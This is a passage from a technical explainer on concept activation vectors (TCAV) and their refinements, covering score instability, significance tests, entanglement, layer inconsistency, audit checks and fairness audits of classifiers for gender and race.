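Counting signs also makes the score unstable. A sensitivity near zero can change sign when the analyst recomputes the CAV with different examples, which switches the picture between counting fully and not counting at all. Wenkmann and Garreau trace lasting variability in TCAV scores to pictures with sensitivities near zero. α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so these pictures each count as about one half.

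The curve is $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. With $\alpha$ close to 0 every picture counts as one half, and with a very large $\alpha$ the result is the ordinary TCAV score. For a whole class, Schnoor, Said and colleagues set the steepness separately for each picture:

1. Compute one CAV from all the available examples.
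2. Estimate the CAV's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the vector would vary if the analyst drew new examples. For a difference of means, this is each set's covariance divided by its number of examples, added together.
3. For each picture $i$ in the class, compute the gradient $z_i$, the sensitivity $S_i$, and the sensitivity's standard error $\tau_i = \sqrt{z_i^\top \Sigma z_i}$.
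4. Divide to get $t_i = S_i / \tau_i$.
5. Average $\Phi(\kappa t_i)$ over the class, where $\kappa$ is a sharpness setting.

They recommend two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information about that sensitivity. The second value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as an older practice in which analysts split the examples into $s$ batches, compute a CAV and a score from each, and average the scores. It needs only one CAV, and for a neutral concept the variance is about a third lower.

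Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and the errors in the three CAV coordinates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.2. Among the ten pictures, $\tau$ is then $0.2\sqrt{1 + 4 + 9} = 0.75$ for those with $a_2$ above 1 and $0.2\sqrt{1 + 0 + 9} = 0.63$ for the others.

| Standard error of each CAV coordinate | Contribution of each picture with $a_2 > 1$ | Contribution of each picture with $a_2 < 1$ | α-TCAV score |
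|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

With a noisy CAV, the score is below 0.5, consistent with the negative mean sensitivity. As the CAV becomes more precise, the score returns to 0.6, although the sensitivities have not changed. α-TCAV therefore accounts for a sensitivity's size only relative to the error in the CAV. A tiny positive sensitivity still counts as 1 if the analyst has enough examples to be sure of its sign, so the method makes scores steadier but doesn't resolve the conflict between counting positive sensitivities and averaging all of them.

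Schnoor, Said and colleagues tested the method on bird photos with ten attributes and ten species, recomputing the CAV 250 times in each setting. To measure accuracy, they compared each photo's contribution with the sign of its sensitivity under a reference CAV built from separate data. The $\kappa = 1$ version was the most accurate when the reference pooled the birds of all species. When the reference gave each species equal weight, the version that matches the batch average was generally more robust. The ranking of concepts hardly changed under either version, so both add little to the older scores for an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most. The researchers also note that smoothing cannot correct a CAV that partly represents something else, such as the mix of species in the examples.

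### When the rest of the network is linear

In the running example, the sensitivity varies between pictures only because the logit has a bend in it. Suppose the analyst chooses a layer after which everything is linear, so that the logit is a weighted sum, $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every picture, and

$$S_{C,k}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Either all of the class's pictures have positive sensitivity or none do, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. With the logit $-a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3$, the sensitivity is +0.4 for every picture and the score is 1. If the weight on $a_2$ drops from 2 to 1, the sensitivity becomes −0.2 and the score is 0. A score of 1 at such a layer doesn't mean that the concept is important, because a sensitivity of 0.001 would give the same score.

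Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state this result as a theorem in *E-TCAV* and note that it usually applies to the average-pooling layer near the end of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of image classifiers. Average pooling replaces each channel's grid of activations with its mean. Because this is also linear, the result can extend one layer further back. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. In two of the architectures they studied, only average pooling and a weighted sum follow the last layers, and every TCAV run at those layers gave exactly 0 or 1. When they used the TCAV implementation in the software library Captum with its default settings, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

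Rahman and colleagues also trained 16 classifiers to detect one known skin feature each, so they knew which concept a method should find. Their own TCAV implementation found it in 11 cases. A method that changed the feature in generated images and recorded the classifier's response found it in all 16. They attribute part of TCAV's weak result to the linear layers, but that can't be the main cause, because four of the five failures were in vision transformers, a different architecture that their explanation doesn't mention.

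Averaging over several CAVs can hide the problem. Suppose an analyst trains 20 CAVs for a concept at a layer of this kind, each with different counterexamples, and 17 of them have a positive dot product with the class weights. The average score is 0.85, which means that 85% of the CAVs gave a positive result for every picture, but it could be misread as meaning that the concept favours the class in 85% of the pictures.

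### E-TCAV: using the last layer as a shortcut

Aslam and colleagues use the linear result to save computing time. Ordinary TCAV runs every picture of the class through the network and computes a gradient for each. At a layer followed only by a weighted sum, the gradient is already known, because it is the list of class weights. E-TCAV works as follows:

1. Compute a difference-of-means CAV at the penultimate layer, the last one before the weighted sum that gives the logits.
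2. Take its dot product with the class weights. The score is 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. Use this score as an estimate for any of the last five layers.

The third step works only if those layers would have given similar scores. To check, they defined the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They measured it for 50 combinations of class and concept in three image classifiers and one text classifier. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. For comparison, two layers whose scores were 0 or 1 at random would have an average agreement of 0.5.

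There were large exceptions. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, agreement fell from 1.00 at the nearest layer to 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 at the four layers before it. For DenseNet on the CelebA face photos, it was only 0.20 at the nearest layer. An SVM gave better agreement than the difference of means in most of the ImageNet tests, and the researchers recommend using it in such cases. Some of the good results were inevitable. In ResNet-50, only average pooling separates the nearest layer from the penultimate one, and averaging over the grid before or after subtracting the means gives the same result. Given the same examples, the two layers must therefore produce the same score.

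The accuracy check used a classifier trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where about 99% of blond people wear no necktie. The network was therefore expected to have learned neckties as a sign of non-blond hair. The difference-of-means CAV gave a necktie score of 1.00 for the non-blond class at every layer tested, while the SVM's average scores ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. However, the expected answer comes from a correlation in the data, not from a test of whether the network uses neckties.

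E-TCAV cut running time by between 12.5% and 32%, depending on the layer and the network, with larger reductions for larger networks. That is modest for a method that skips every gradient calculation, probably because the analyst still has to collect activations and compute the CAV. However, the estimate is always 0 or 1. If a layer's true score is 0.6, as in the running example, a single E-TCAV run will be off by at least 0.4.

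### Large changes and missing concepts

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small step, which may differ from the effect of a large one. In the running example, a picture with activations (1, 0.9, 0.5) has a sensitivity of −0.8 because $a_2$ is just below 1. But a step of length 1, the average distance between the concept examples and the others, moves the activations to (1.8, 1.5, 0.5) and raises the logit from 0.5 to 0.7, even though the derivative is negative.

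The effect on the probability also depends on the logit's starting value. With two classes, widening the gap between their logits from 0 to 0.4 raises the probability of the leading class from 50% to 60%. Widening it from 4 to 4.4 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 98.8%.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues replaced the derivative with a step of fixed length and measured the change in the class's probability. They tested this on images of lymph node tissue, raising the contrast of the cancerous samples so that a network could learn to rely on contrast. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded the true effect on the prediction. When they ranked the images by effect, the finite step had a Kendall's τ of 0.85 and the derivative −0.09, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The advantage was smaller on pictures of clothing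 with altered textures, where the finite step put 64% of pairs in the right order and the derivative 53%. The analyst has to choose the length of the step, but Pfau and colleagues report that results varied little for lengths between 1 and 10.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether the concept is present in the picture. In the running example, a picture is on the concept side of the boundary if $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$ is more than 1.9. A picture at (3, 0.5, 0) is on the concept side but has a sensitivity of −0.8, while one at (0, 1.2, 5) is on the other side and has a sensitivity of +0.4. Similarly, a photo of a man can have a positive sensitivity to "female". This means a small shift towards "female" would raise the logit, not that anything female in the photo contributed to it.

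Schrouff and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on both the slope and the amount of the concept. Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) compares a picture's activations $a$ with a baseline $a'$, such as the activations for a black image:

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt.$$

The first factor is how much farther the picture is along the CAV than the baseline, and the integral is the average sensitivity along the straight line between them. If the baseline is the picture's activations minus some of the concept, $a' = a - \lambda v$, the formula reduces to $h(a) - h(a')$, the change in output from removing that much of the concept. For the picture at (2, 1.5, 0.5) and $\lambda = 1$, the baseline is (1.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the ICS is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, half the sensitivity at the picture itself. The result depends on the baseline,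 which the analyst chooses.

Values for individual pictures can be more useful than a class score. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Accuracy was 69% for participants without explanations, 65% for those who saw only class-level results, and 82% for those who also saw the ICS values for each picture. The task favoured explanations of single pictures, and many of the pictures were hard cases.

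The choice of measure can also change the conclusion about a protected attribute. For ImageNet's "basketball" class, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, close to the scores of 1 for the ball and the hoop. The ICS values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, while the ball had the largest effect. The researchers caution that this result does not prove the network is unbiased.

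## How far a score can be trusted

TCAV and ICS gave conflicting results about gender in the "basketball" class, and nobody can tell which was right without knowing what the network relies on. Researchers can only test a score on a network whose dependence on the concept they can establish in some other way.

### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues had such a case in their captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a copy of the pictures with a different level of caption noise. At zero noise, the caption always matched the picture. At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in about three pictures out of ten.

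To find out whether a network had learned from the picture or the caption, they removed the captions and measured accuracy again, reasoning that it would stay high only if the network had used the picture. The researchers then computed one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, the networks stayed accurate without captions at every noise level, and the picture's TCAV score was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's score rose with the noise.

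Fifty crowd workers saw saliency maps from the same networks and identified the more important concept 52% of the time. In each of six tasks, they rated how important the picture and the caption were on ten-point scales. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong concept higher. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led workers to the right answer, the other did not. The experiment shows that people misread the maps, but the workers didn't see any TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people would read those correctly.

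The match with caption-free accuracy is encouraging, but it comes from only three classes and two concepts. Caption-free accuracy is also an incomplete reference, because a network that can classify the picture alone may still use a caption when there is one. And gender is harder to separate from hair and clothing than a caption is from a picture of a cab.

### The significance test

Two sets of random pictures also produce a CAV, and that CAV also produces a score. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures and a new set of random pictures each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores, with 0.5 as the value expected by chance:

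$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{R}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average score, $s_T$ the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ the number of runs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, allows for testing more than one hypothesis. Kim and colleagues divide by two.

The test removed some odd results. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class, but its CAVs failed the test. Wherever the CAVs passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures. *Explaining Explainability* uses a variant that compares the scores of 30 CAVs per concept with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, and requires a p-value below 0.01.

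One weakness is that $t$ grows with the number of runs. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 runs, $t$ is 0.67 and the result is not significant. With 500 runs, $t$ is 3.35 and the p-value is about 0.001, although the concept is no more important than before.

An average score of 0.5 can hide extreme scores. At a layer followed only by a weighted sum, every score is 0 or 1. Scores for random directions average 0.5 there, but any one of them would look like a very strong effect.

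The repeated runs are also not independent tests of the concept, because they share the same concept pictures. Suppose the "concept" is just 50 random photos, and each run compares them with 50 new random photos at a layer of this kind. With a difference-of-means CAV, the sensitivity in run $j$ is

$$S_j = g \cdot \mu_+ - g \cdot \mu_{-,j},$$

where $g$ is the gradient. The first term is the same in every run. If it happens to be one standard error above the average for random photos, $S_j$ will be positive in about 84% of the runs, and the average score will be 0.84. With 500 runs and Kim and colleagues' correction, the concept fails the test only if the first term is within about 0.13 standard errors of the average. That happens about 10% of the time, so roughly nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass.

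### Robust CAVs and the permutation test

Pfau and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They tested two concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, at five layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Standard TCAV gave a significant result every time. They argue that this happens because scores from random vectors are not normally distributed and vary more than the t-test assumes.

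Their alternative, robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), combines the finite step described earlier with a permutation test:

1. Centre the class score by subtracting 0.5, so that zero means no consistent effect. Call the result $S$.
2. Shuffle the concept labels among the example pictures, train a new vector on the shuffled labels and compute its centred score. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as $S$.
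4. Correct for the number of tests.

If 40 of the 500 shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 0.08. The shuffled vectors come from the same pictures as the real one, so they show how large a score these pictures can produce with randomly shuffled labels.

With this test and the correction, RCAV reported no effects for either pair. Pfau and colleagues also varied the two parts of the method separately. The table gives the share of false positives for texture and sharks before the correction.

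| Significance test | Score from a finite step | Score from the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test made the bigger difference, but the ordinary score still gave 60% false positives with the better test. These rates depend on a guess. Pfau and colleagues chose pairs of concepts and classes where an effect seemed unlikely, but nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses texture to recognise a shark.

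A test can also have few false positives because it rarely detects anything. At a layer followed only by a weighted sum, the real vector and every shuffled vector have a centred score of +0.5 or −0.5. Every shuffled score is then at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 1 even if the network depends heavily on the concept. An auditor testing such a layer should compare the sizes of the sensitivities instead of the scores.

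### How much the score varies between runs

Even when an effect is real, its score may change each time the analyst draws new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5, which would support different conclusions. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The sensitivity for each picture is a weighted sum of the CAV's coordinates, so its variance falls at the same rate.

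They checked this on images, text, a table of incomes, and models that combine images with text. For each value of $N$ they tried, from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs, and they repeated the procedure ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as predicted in all four cases.

In many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first as examples were added and then levelled off, probably because of the near-zero sensitivities described earlier. If a picture's true sensitivity is zero, the estimate will be positive about half the time, however precise the CAV is. These errors don't average out over the class, because all the pictures share one CAV and can change sign together. If 20% of a class's pictures are of this kind and always change sign together, the score jumps by 0.2 whenever they do. If a picture's true sensitivity is tiny but not zero, the sign of its estimate would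 settle with enough examples, so for some classes the plateau may be temporary.

The $1/N$ result also leaves out part of the uncertainty, because it treats the concept pictures as fixed. For a difference of means, the two sets contribute separately. If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets and there are 50 concept pictures, the variance of that coordinate of the CAV is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{50} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

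If an analyst has only 50 photos of women, going from 50 to 500 random photos lowers this variance from $0.040\sigma^2$ to $0.022\sigma^2$, but no number of random photos can bring it below $0.020\sigma^2$.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using a difference of means and as many random examples as possible to get a stable vector. To get a stable score, they recommend splitting the examples into several batches and averaging the scores. The average of $s$ independent runs has $1/s$ the variance of a single run.

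Schnoor, Said and colleagues dispute the advice about splitting. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which push each picture's expected contribution towards 0.5. Take one picture whose true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when a single CAV uses all the examples, and another whose true sensitivity is zero:

| True sensitivity | Number of runs | Expected contribution | Standard deviation |
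|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors above zero | 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two standard errors above zero | 16 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Zero | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | 16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Splitting the examples into batches helps greatly with the neutral picture, but it makes a clearly positive one look doubtful. An averaged score of 0.69 may therefore reflect small batches as much as a weak effect, and two audits with different batch sizes are not directly comparable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues prefer to train a single CAV on all the examples and use α-TCAV to smooth the signs.

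### Different answers at different layers

More data will not help if two layers give different answers. *Explaining Explainability* defines two CAVs as consistent if adding the first to one layer has the same effect as adding the second to a later layer. With $f$ as the part of the network between the layers, this requires

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every input. Many networks apply the function $\max(0, a)$ between layers, which rules this out. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to a neuron. If the neuron is at 2, the value after the function rises from 2 to 3. If it is at −3, the value is 0 both before and after the change. No single $v_2$ matches both cases. The researchers proved that $f$ must be linear, apart from a possible component that repeats exactly at intervals of $v_1$, which they consider unlikely in practice.

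To see the consequences, the researchers made Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. Combinations of colour, shape and texture define the classes, so the researchers know which concepts matter. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers for shape were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet-50, "striped" favoured the tiger and leopard classes at a late layer, but the classes seemed insensitive to it at earlier layers. Accuracy for "striped" was above 96% at every layer tested, so it could not be used to decide which result to believe.

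They also used a consistency score to measure how often this happens. It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the chance level and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5. The score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 combinations of class and concept in ResNet-50. Most results were fairly consistent, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ResNet-50 scores were 0.5 or lower.

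Scores from different layers can differ without any of them being wrong, because the CAVs may represent different parts of the same concept. When the researchers generated images to match a "car" CAV, early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. For gender, an early layer might represent colours and textures common in photos of women, and a later one might represent whole faces.

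The layer also affects predictions for individual pictures. In Pfau and colleagues' work, the poor ranking by derivatives on the tissue images came from an early layer, where derivatives put 45% of pairs in the right order. At three later layers the figure was 68% to 70%, compared with 83% to 91% for RCAV. The layer mattered for RCAV too, which detected the effect of texture on the clothing pictures at only two neighbouring layers.

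### A vector that carries more than its concept

A "female" CAV may also represent clothing, in which case its score partly measures the network's response to clothes. *Explaining Explainability* studied this problem, called entanglement, by training networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs increased with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as CAVs trained repeatedly for a single concept.

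The scores changed too. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first version only those two concepts had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored highly. The network still recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers concluded that it probably did not use red. Their conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because red could raise the logit slightly without causing errors.

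In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same problem in celebrity photos. They trained networks on CelebA to recognise blond hair and computed CAVs for the labelled attributes. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both are common in pictures of men, while those for "moustache" and "make-up" pointed in opposing directions. These were pattern CAVs, so using pattern CAVs does not prevent entanglement.

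The earlier necktie example, in which 2% of the women and 40% of the men wear neckties, shows how this can mislead. Suppose the collection has equal numbers of women and men, and the layer has a gender neuron (1 for women, 0 for men) followed by the necktie neuron. The mean activation for women minus the mean for men is (1, −0.38), or (0.93, −0.36) after scaling to length 1. If a class's logit equals the necktie neuron, the sensitivity to "female" is −0.36 for every picture and the TCAV score is 0. The network therefore appears to penalise women, although the logit depends only on neckties.

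Making the CAVs perpendicular does not fix this, because the necktie vector is entangled as well. Few women wear neckties in this collection, so the difference between wearers and non-wearers is (−0.57, 1). Subtracting the part of the "female" vector that lies along this direction gives (0.87, 0.50) after scaling. The sensitivity is now +0.50 and the TCAV score is 1, which is just as wrong in the other direction.

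Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the vectors together, adding an adjustable penalty for nonzero cosine similarities to the usual training objective. Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so and still detected their concepts almost as well. In the necktie example, turning both vectors by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives a "female" vector of about (1.00, 0.08). That is much closer to the correct (1, 0), but the sensitivity is still slightly positive and the TCAV score remains 1.

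A concept classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the concept is entangled with others. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, using activations from ResNet-50. For each object, they then trained a second classifier, using the first one's false positives as its positive examples. None of these pictures contained the object, yet the second classifiers were right 74% of the time on average when tested on the real objects, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing.

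The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The researchers infer that much of the original accuracy came from features that merely accompany the object. But part of the similarity comes from how they selected the mistakes. They chose images that scored highly along the first vector, so a second vector trained on those images would point in a similar direction even if the first represented horses perfectly. The experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents only its concept, but it doesn't establish how much of a typical CAV reflects other features.

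A vector can also fail when its scores look good. *Explaining Explainability* tested a melanoma classifier for medical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. CAVs trained against random pictures were only 50% to 65% accurate, so the researchers instead used pictures in which the concept was labelled "absent", which raised accuracy to 60–75%. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. But CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other, probably because they shared the same counterexamples. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret the scores.

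### Dependence on position

To check whether a CAV represents a concept in only one part of the picture, *Explaining Explainability* measures how much of the CAV lies at each position in the layer's grid:

$$n_{r,c} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{r,c,d}^2},$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the row and column and $d$ is the channel. If these values are large at the top of the grid and close to zero at the bottom, the bottom hardly affects the sensitivity. Squaring matters because positive and negative weights could otherwise cancel. Two weights of 0.6 and −0.6 average zero, but their combined length is 0.85.

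The researchers trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They computed one CAV from examples with stripes on the left and another from examples with stripes on the right. The first CAV had a high score for this class, but the second CAV's score often did not differ significantly from chance. Here the dependence on position was useful because it correctly showed that the network treats the two sides differently. The difference was smaller in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

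A score can mislead if the CAV has a position bias that the analyst doesn't know about. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture. When the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures, the CAV became more accurate and its scores were significant at more layers. A single CAV can also be lopsided by chance. For "striped", the map of $n_{r,c}$ was uneven for each CAV, but the average over many CAVs was uniform. Photos of faces are often cropped to put the eyes and hair in the same places, so a "female" CAV made from them may work poorly on pictures of people standing in a room.

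### Checks an auditor can run

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same three failures, proposes judging an explanation method by its usefulness for a specific purpose and user. An auditor's purpose is to find out whether a network's decisions depend on a protected attribute such as gender. A developer who controls the example pictures or the network can manipulate the scores, so the auditor should choose the examples independently. The following checks address the problems above:

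1. **Test the CAV on difficult examples.** For "female", these could be women with short hair and neckties and men with long hair and make-up. If accuracy drops sharply, the vector probably relies on the proxies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest checking whether the vector responds to the right region of the picture and whether it survives changes to the image.
2. **Compare the CAV with others.** Compute CAVs for clothing, hair, make-up and setting, and look at the cosine similarities. A high similarity between "female" and "make-up", or between two concepts with opposite meanings, is a reason to rebuild the example sets.
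3. **Map the CAV's position dependence.** Average the map over several CAVs, flip the example pictures at random and see whether the scores change.
4. **Use several layers and report all of them.** Leave out layers followed only by linear steps, or report the size of the sensitivity there. Choosing the layer after seeing the scores would allow an auditor to find almost any answer.
5. **Shuffle the labels.** Mix the "female" and "male" labels, retrain the CAV and repeat this at least 500 times. With six layers and a threshold of 0.05, the corrected threshold is 0.0083, so at most four of 500 shuffled scores may be as extreme as the real one.
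6. **Resample both sets of pictures.** Drawing new concept pictures as well as new counterexamples shows how much the result depends on the particular photos. Report the spread of the scores and the average sensitivity alongside the TCAV score.
7. **Include cases with known answers.** Test a concept that should not matter, then train a copy of the network to rely on a visible mark and check that the method detects it. A method that fails either test on this architecture is unlikely to give a reliable answer about gender.
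8. **Change the input where possible.** Edit a necktie out of a photo and record how the prediction changes. If the prediction moves as much as the "female" score suggested, the network may be responding to the necktie. Because an auditor can't edit gender in the same way, this check works best for proxies.

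## What the scores have shown about gender and race

Kim and colleagues ran the first audits for gender and race on two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Neither network has an output class for gender or race, so the team got concept pictures from photo collections and an image search engine. They used relative CAVs, which contrast each group with the others.

The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Other researchers had already noticed that pictures of ping-pong balls were strongly correlated with a particular race, and the TCAV scores confirmed this. The race signal for ping-pong balls was stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes affected the zebra class from earlier layers on.

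Kim and colleagues interpret a high score near the output as a sign that the concept influences the prediction more directly. Part of the increase in scores toward the output could instead be an artifact of the method, because the score from a single CAV can only be 0 or 1 once the remaining layers are linear. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the networks miss more aprons when men wear them, so the scores are evidence of an association inside the network but don't show that error rates are unequal.

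The survey *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a similar audit of a network that rates "doctorness" in photos. The concept "not woman" greatly increased the network's confidence that a person was a doctor, much like the hypothetical case in Pichai's speech.

### Networks with a known amount of bias

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether TCAV scores track the size of a bias. They trained five copies of an image classifier to tell doctors from nurses, varying the share of men and women in each class. They measured the accuracy gap between the sexes within each class and averaged the two gaps. When all the doctors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, the network recognised 81% of male doctors and 63% of female doctors.

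The table compares the accuracy gaps with the TCAV scores, all in percent. The last column is the difference between the scores for "men" and "women", averaged over the two classes.

| Training photos | Accuracy gap | Doctor class: men / women | Nurse class: men / women | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors male, all nurses female | 19.4 | 100 / 54 | 98 / 56 | 44.0 |
| 75% of doctors male, 75% of nurses female | 3.7 | 96 / 57 | 93 / 57 | 37.5 |
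| Balanced | 2.0 | 89 / 82 | 90 / 84 | 6.5 |
| 25% of doctors male, 25% of nurses female | 9.2 | 58 / 91 | 60 / 92 | 32.5 |
| All doctors female, all nurses male | 25.9 | 62 / 94 | 61 / 98 | 34.5 |

The scores separate the balanced network from the others, but they are a poor guide to how biased a network is. A network with an accuracy gap of 3.7 points has a larger score difference than one with a gap of 25.9.

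Some scores are also hard to reconcile with a clean gender direction. The counterexamples for each concept were pictures of the opposite sex, so the two CAVs should point in nearly opposite directions and their scores should add up to about 100. But in the balanced network they add up to 171 for doctors, and in the network whose training images of nurses were all female, "men" scored 98 for the nurse class.

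One possible reason for the second result is that TCAV measures sensitivity for one logit at a time. If a step towards "men" raises the doctor logit by 0.5 and the nurse logit by 0.1, both sensitivities are positive, even though the probability of "nurse" falls. With two classes, an auditor would do better to use the difference between the logits.

Tong and Kagal also had trouble with the example pictures. They first tried a standard collection of face photos, which worked poorly because their own photos showed whole bodies. They then used 100 pictures per concept from an image search, but these showed mostly white people. In a second experiment with basketball and volleyball players, this raised the gender scores for the volleyball class, which then reflected race as well as gender. They concluded that TCAV took about as much work as collecting labelled test photos and comparing accuracy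 directly, and was worse at estimating the degree of bias.

### A definition of fairness based on sensitivity

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, based a definition of fairness on conceptual sensitivity. They used TabNet, a network designed for tabular data, and defined a concept as a condition on a column, such as "gender = female". Their TCAV score is the mean sensitivity over a class, $\bar{S}$, rather than the share of positive sensitivities.

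A classifier is fair in their sense if it is equally sensitive to both values of the attribute, for every class:

$$\left|\bar{S}_{\text{female}} - \bar{S}_{\text{male}}\right| = 0.$$

If the same rows define both concepts, the "male" vector is the "female" vector reversed, so $\bar{S}_{\text{male}} = -\bar{S}_{\text{female}}$ and the absolute difference is $2|\bar{S}_{\text{female}}|$. The two scores can therefore be equal only if both are zero.

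Their second version replaces the dot product with the angle between the gradient and the CAV. They compute this angle for each row and call the classifier fair if the average is 90°. A small step along the CAV raises the logit if the angle is less than 90°, lowers it if the angle is greater, and leaves it unchanged at 90°. Unlike sensitivities, angles don't depend on the scale of a layer's activations, so they are easier to compare.

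Both versions rely on averages, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. In the three-neuron example, the gradient (−1, 2, 3) makes an angle of 84° with the CAV, and the gradient (−1, 0, 3) makes an angle of 105°. If six pictures have the first gradient and four have the second, the average angle is 92°, which is close to "fair" even though the concept matters for every picture.

Pendyala and Choi tested the idea on the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They began with five concepts, listed here from the highest to the lowest share of people earning below $50,000 in the training data: being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. The scores ranked the concepts in the same order.

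For the fairness test, the researchers altered the training data to produce several TabNets with different demographic parity gaps. When a network predicted high incomes for far fewer women than men, the angle for "female" was well above 90° and the angle for "male" was well below it. Both angles approached 90° as the gap approached zero, and the mean sensitivities changed correspondingly.

The result shows that the parity gap and the sensitivity can change together, in one dataset with one attribute. Altering the link between gender and income in the training data would probably change both. A harder test would use networks in which the two have different causes. Pendyala and Choi's main argument for their measure is that, unlike demographic parity, it can show which layers contribute to biased predictions.

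### Sentiment about identity groups

Researchers studying text models can write their own concept examples, which gives them more control than searching for photos. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) used such examples to audit a public classifier for toxic comments. The classifier's developer had trained it on about 1.8 million online comments, with an objective meant to reduce bias against identity groups.

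The researchers chose 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the sentence "They are ___". They averaged the activations for 50 such sentences to get each CAV, without subtracting the activations for any counterexamples. They made 100 CAVs per concept and computed each TCAV score on 1,000 random tweets.

For the label "toxicity", very negative sentences had an average score of 0.87 and negative ones 0.47, while the other three levels had scores of 0. This is how a toxicity classifier should behave. They then replaced "They" with the name of a group:

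| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
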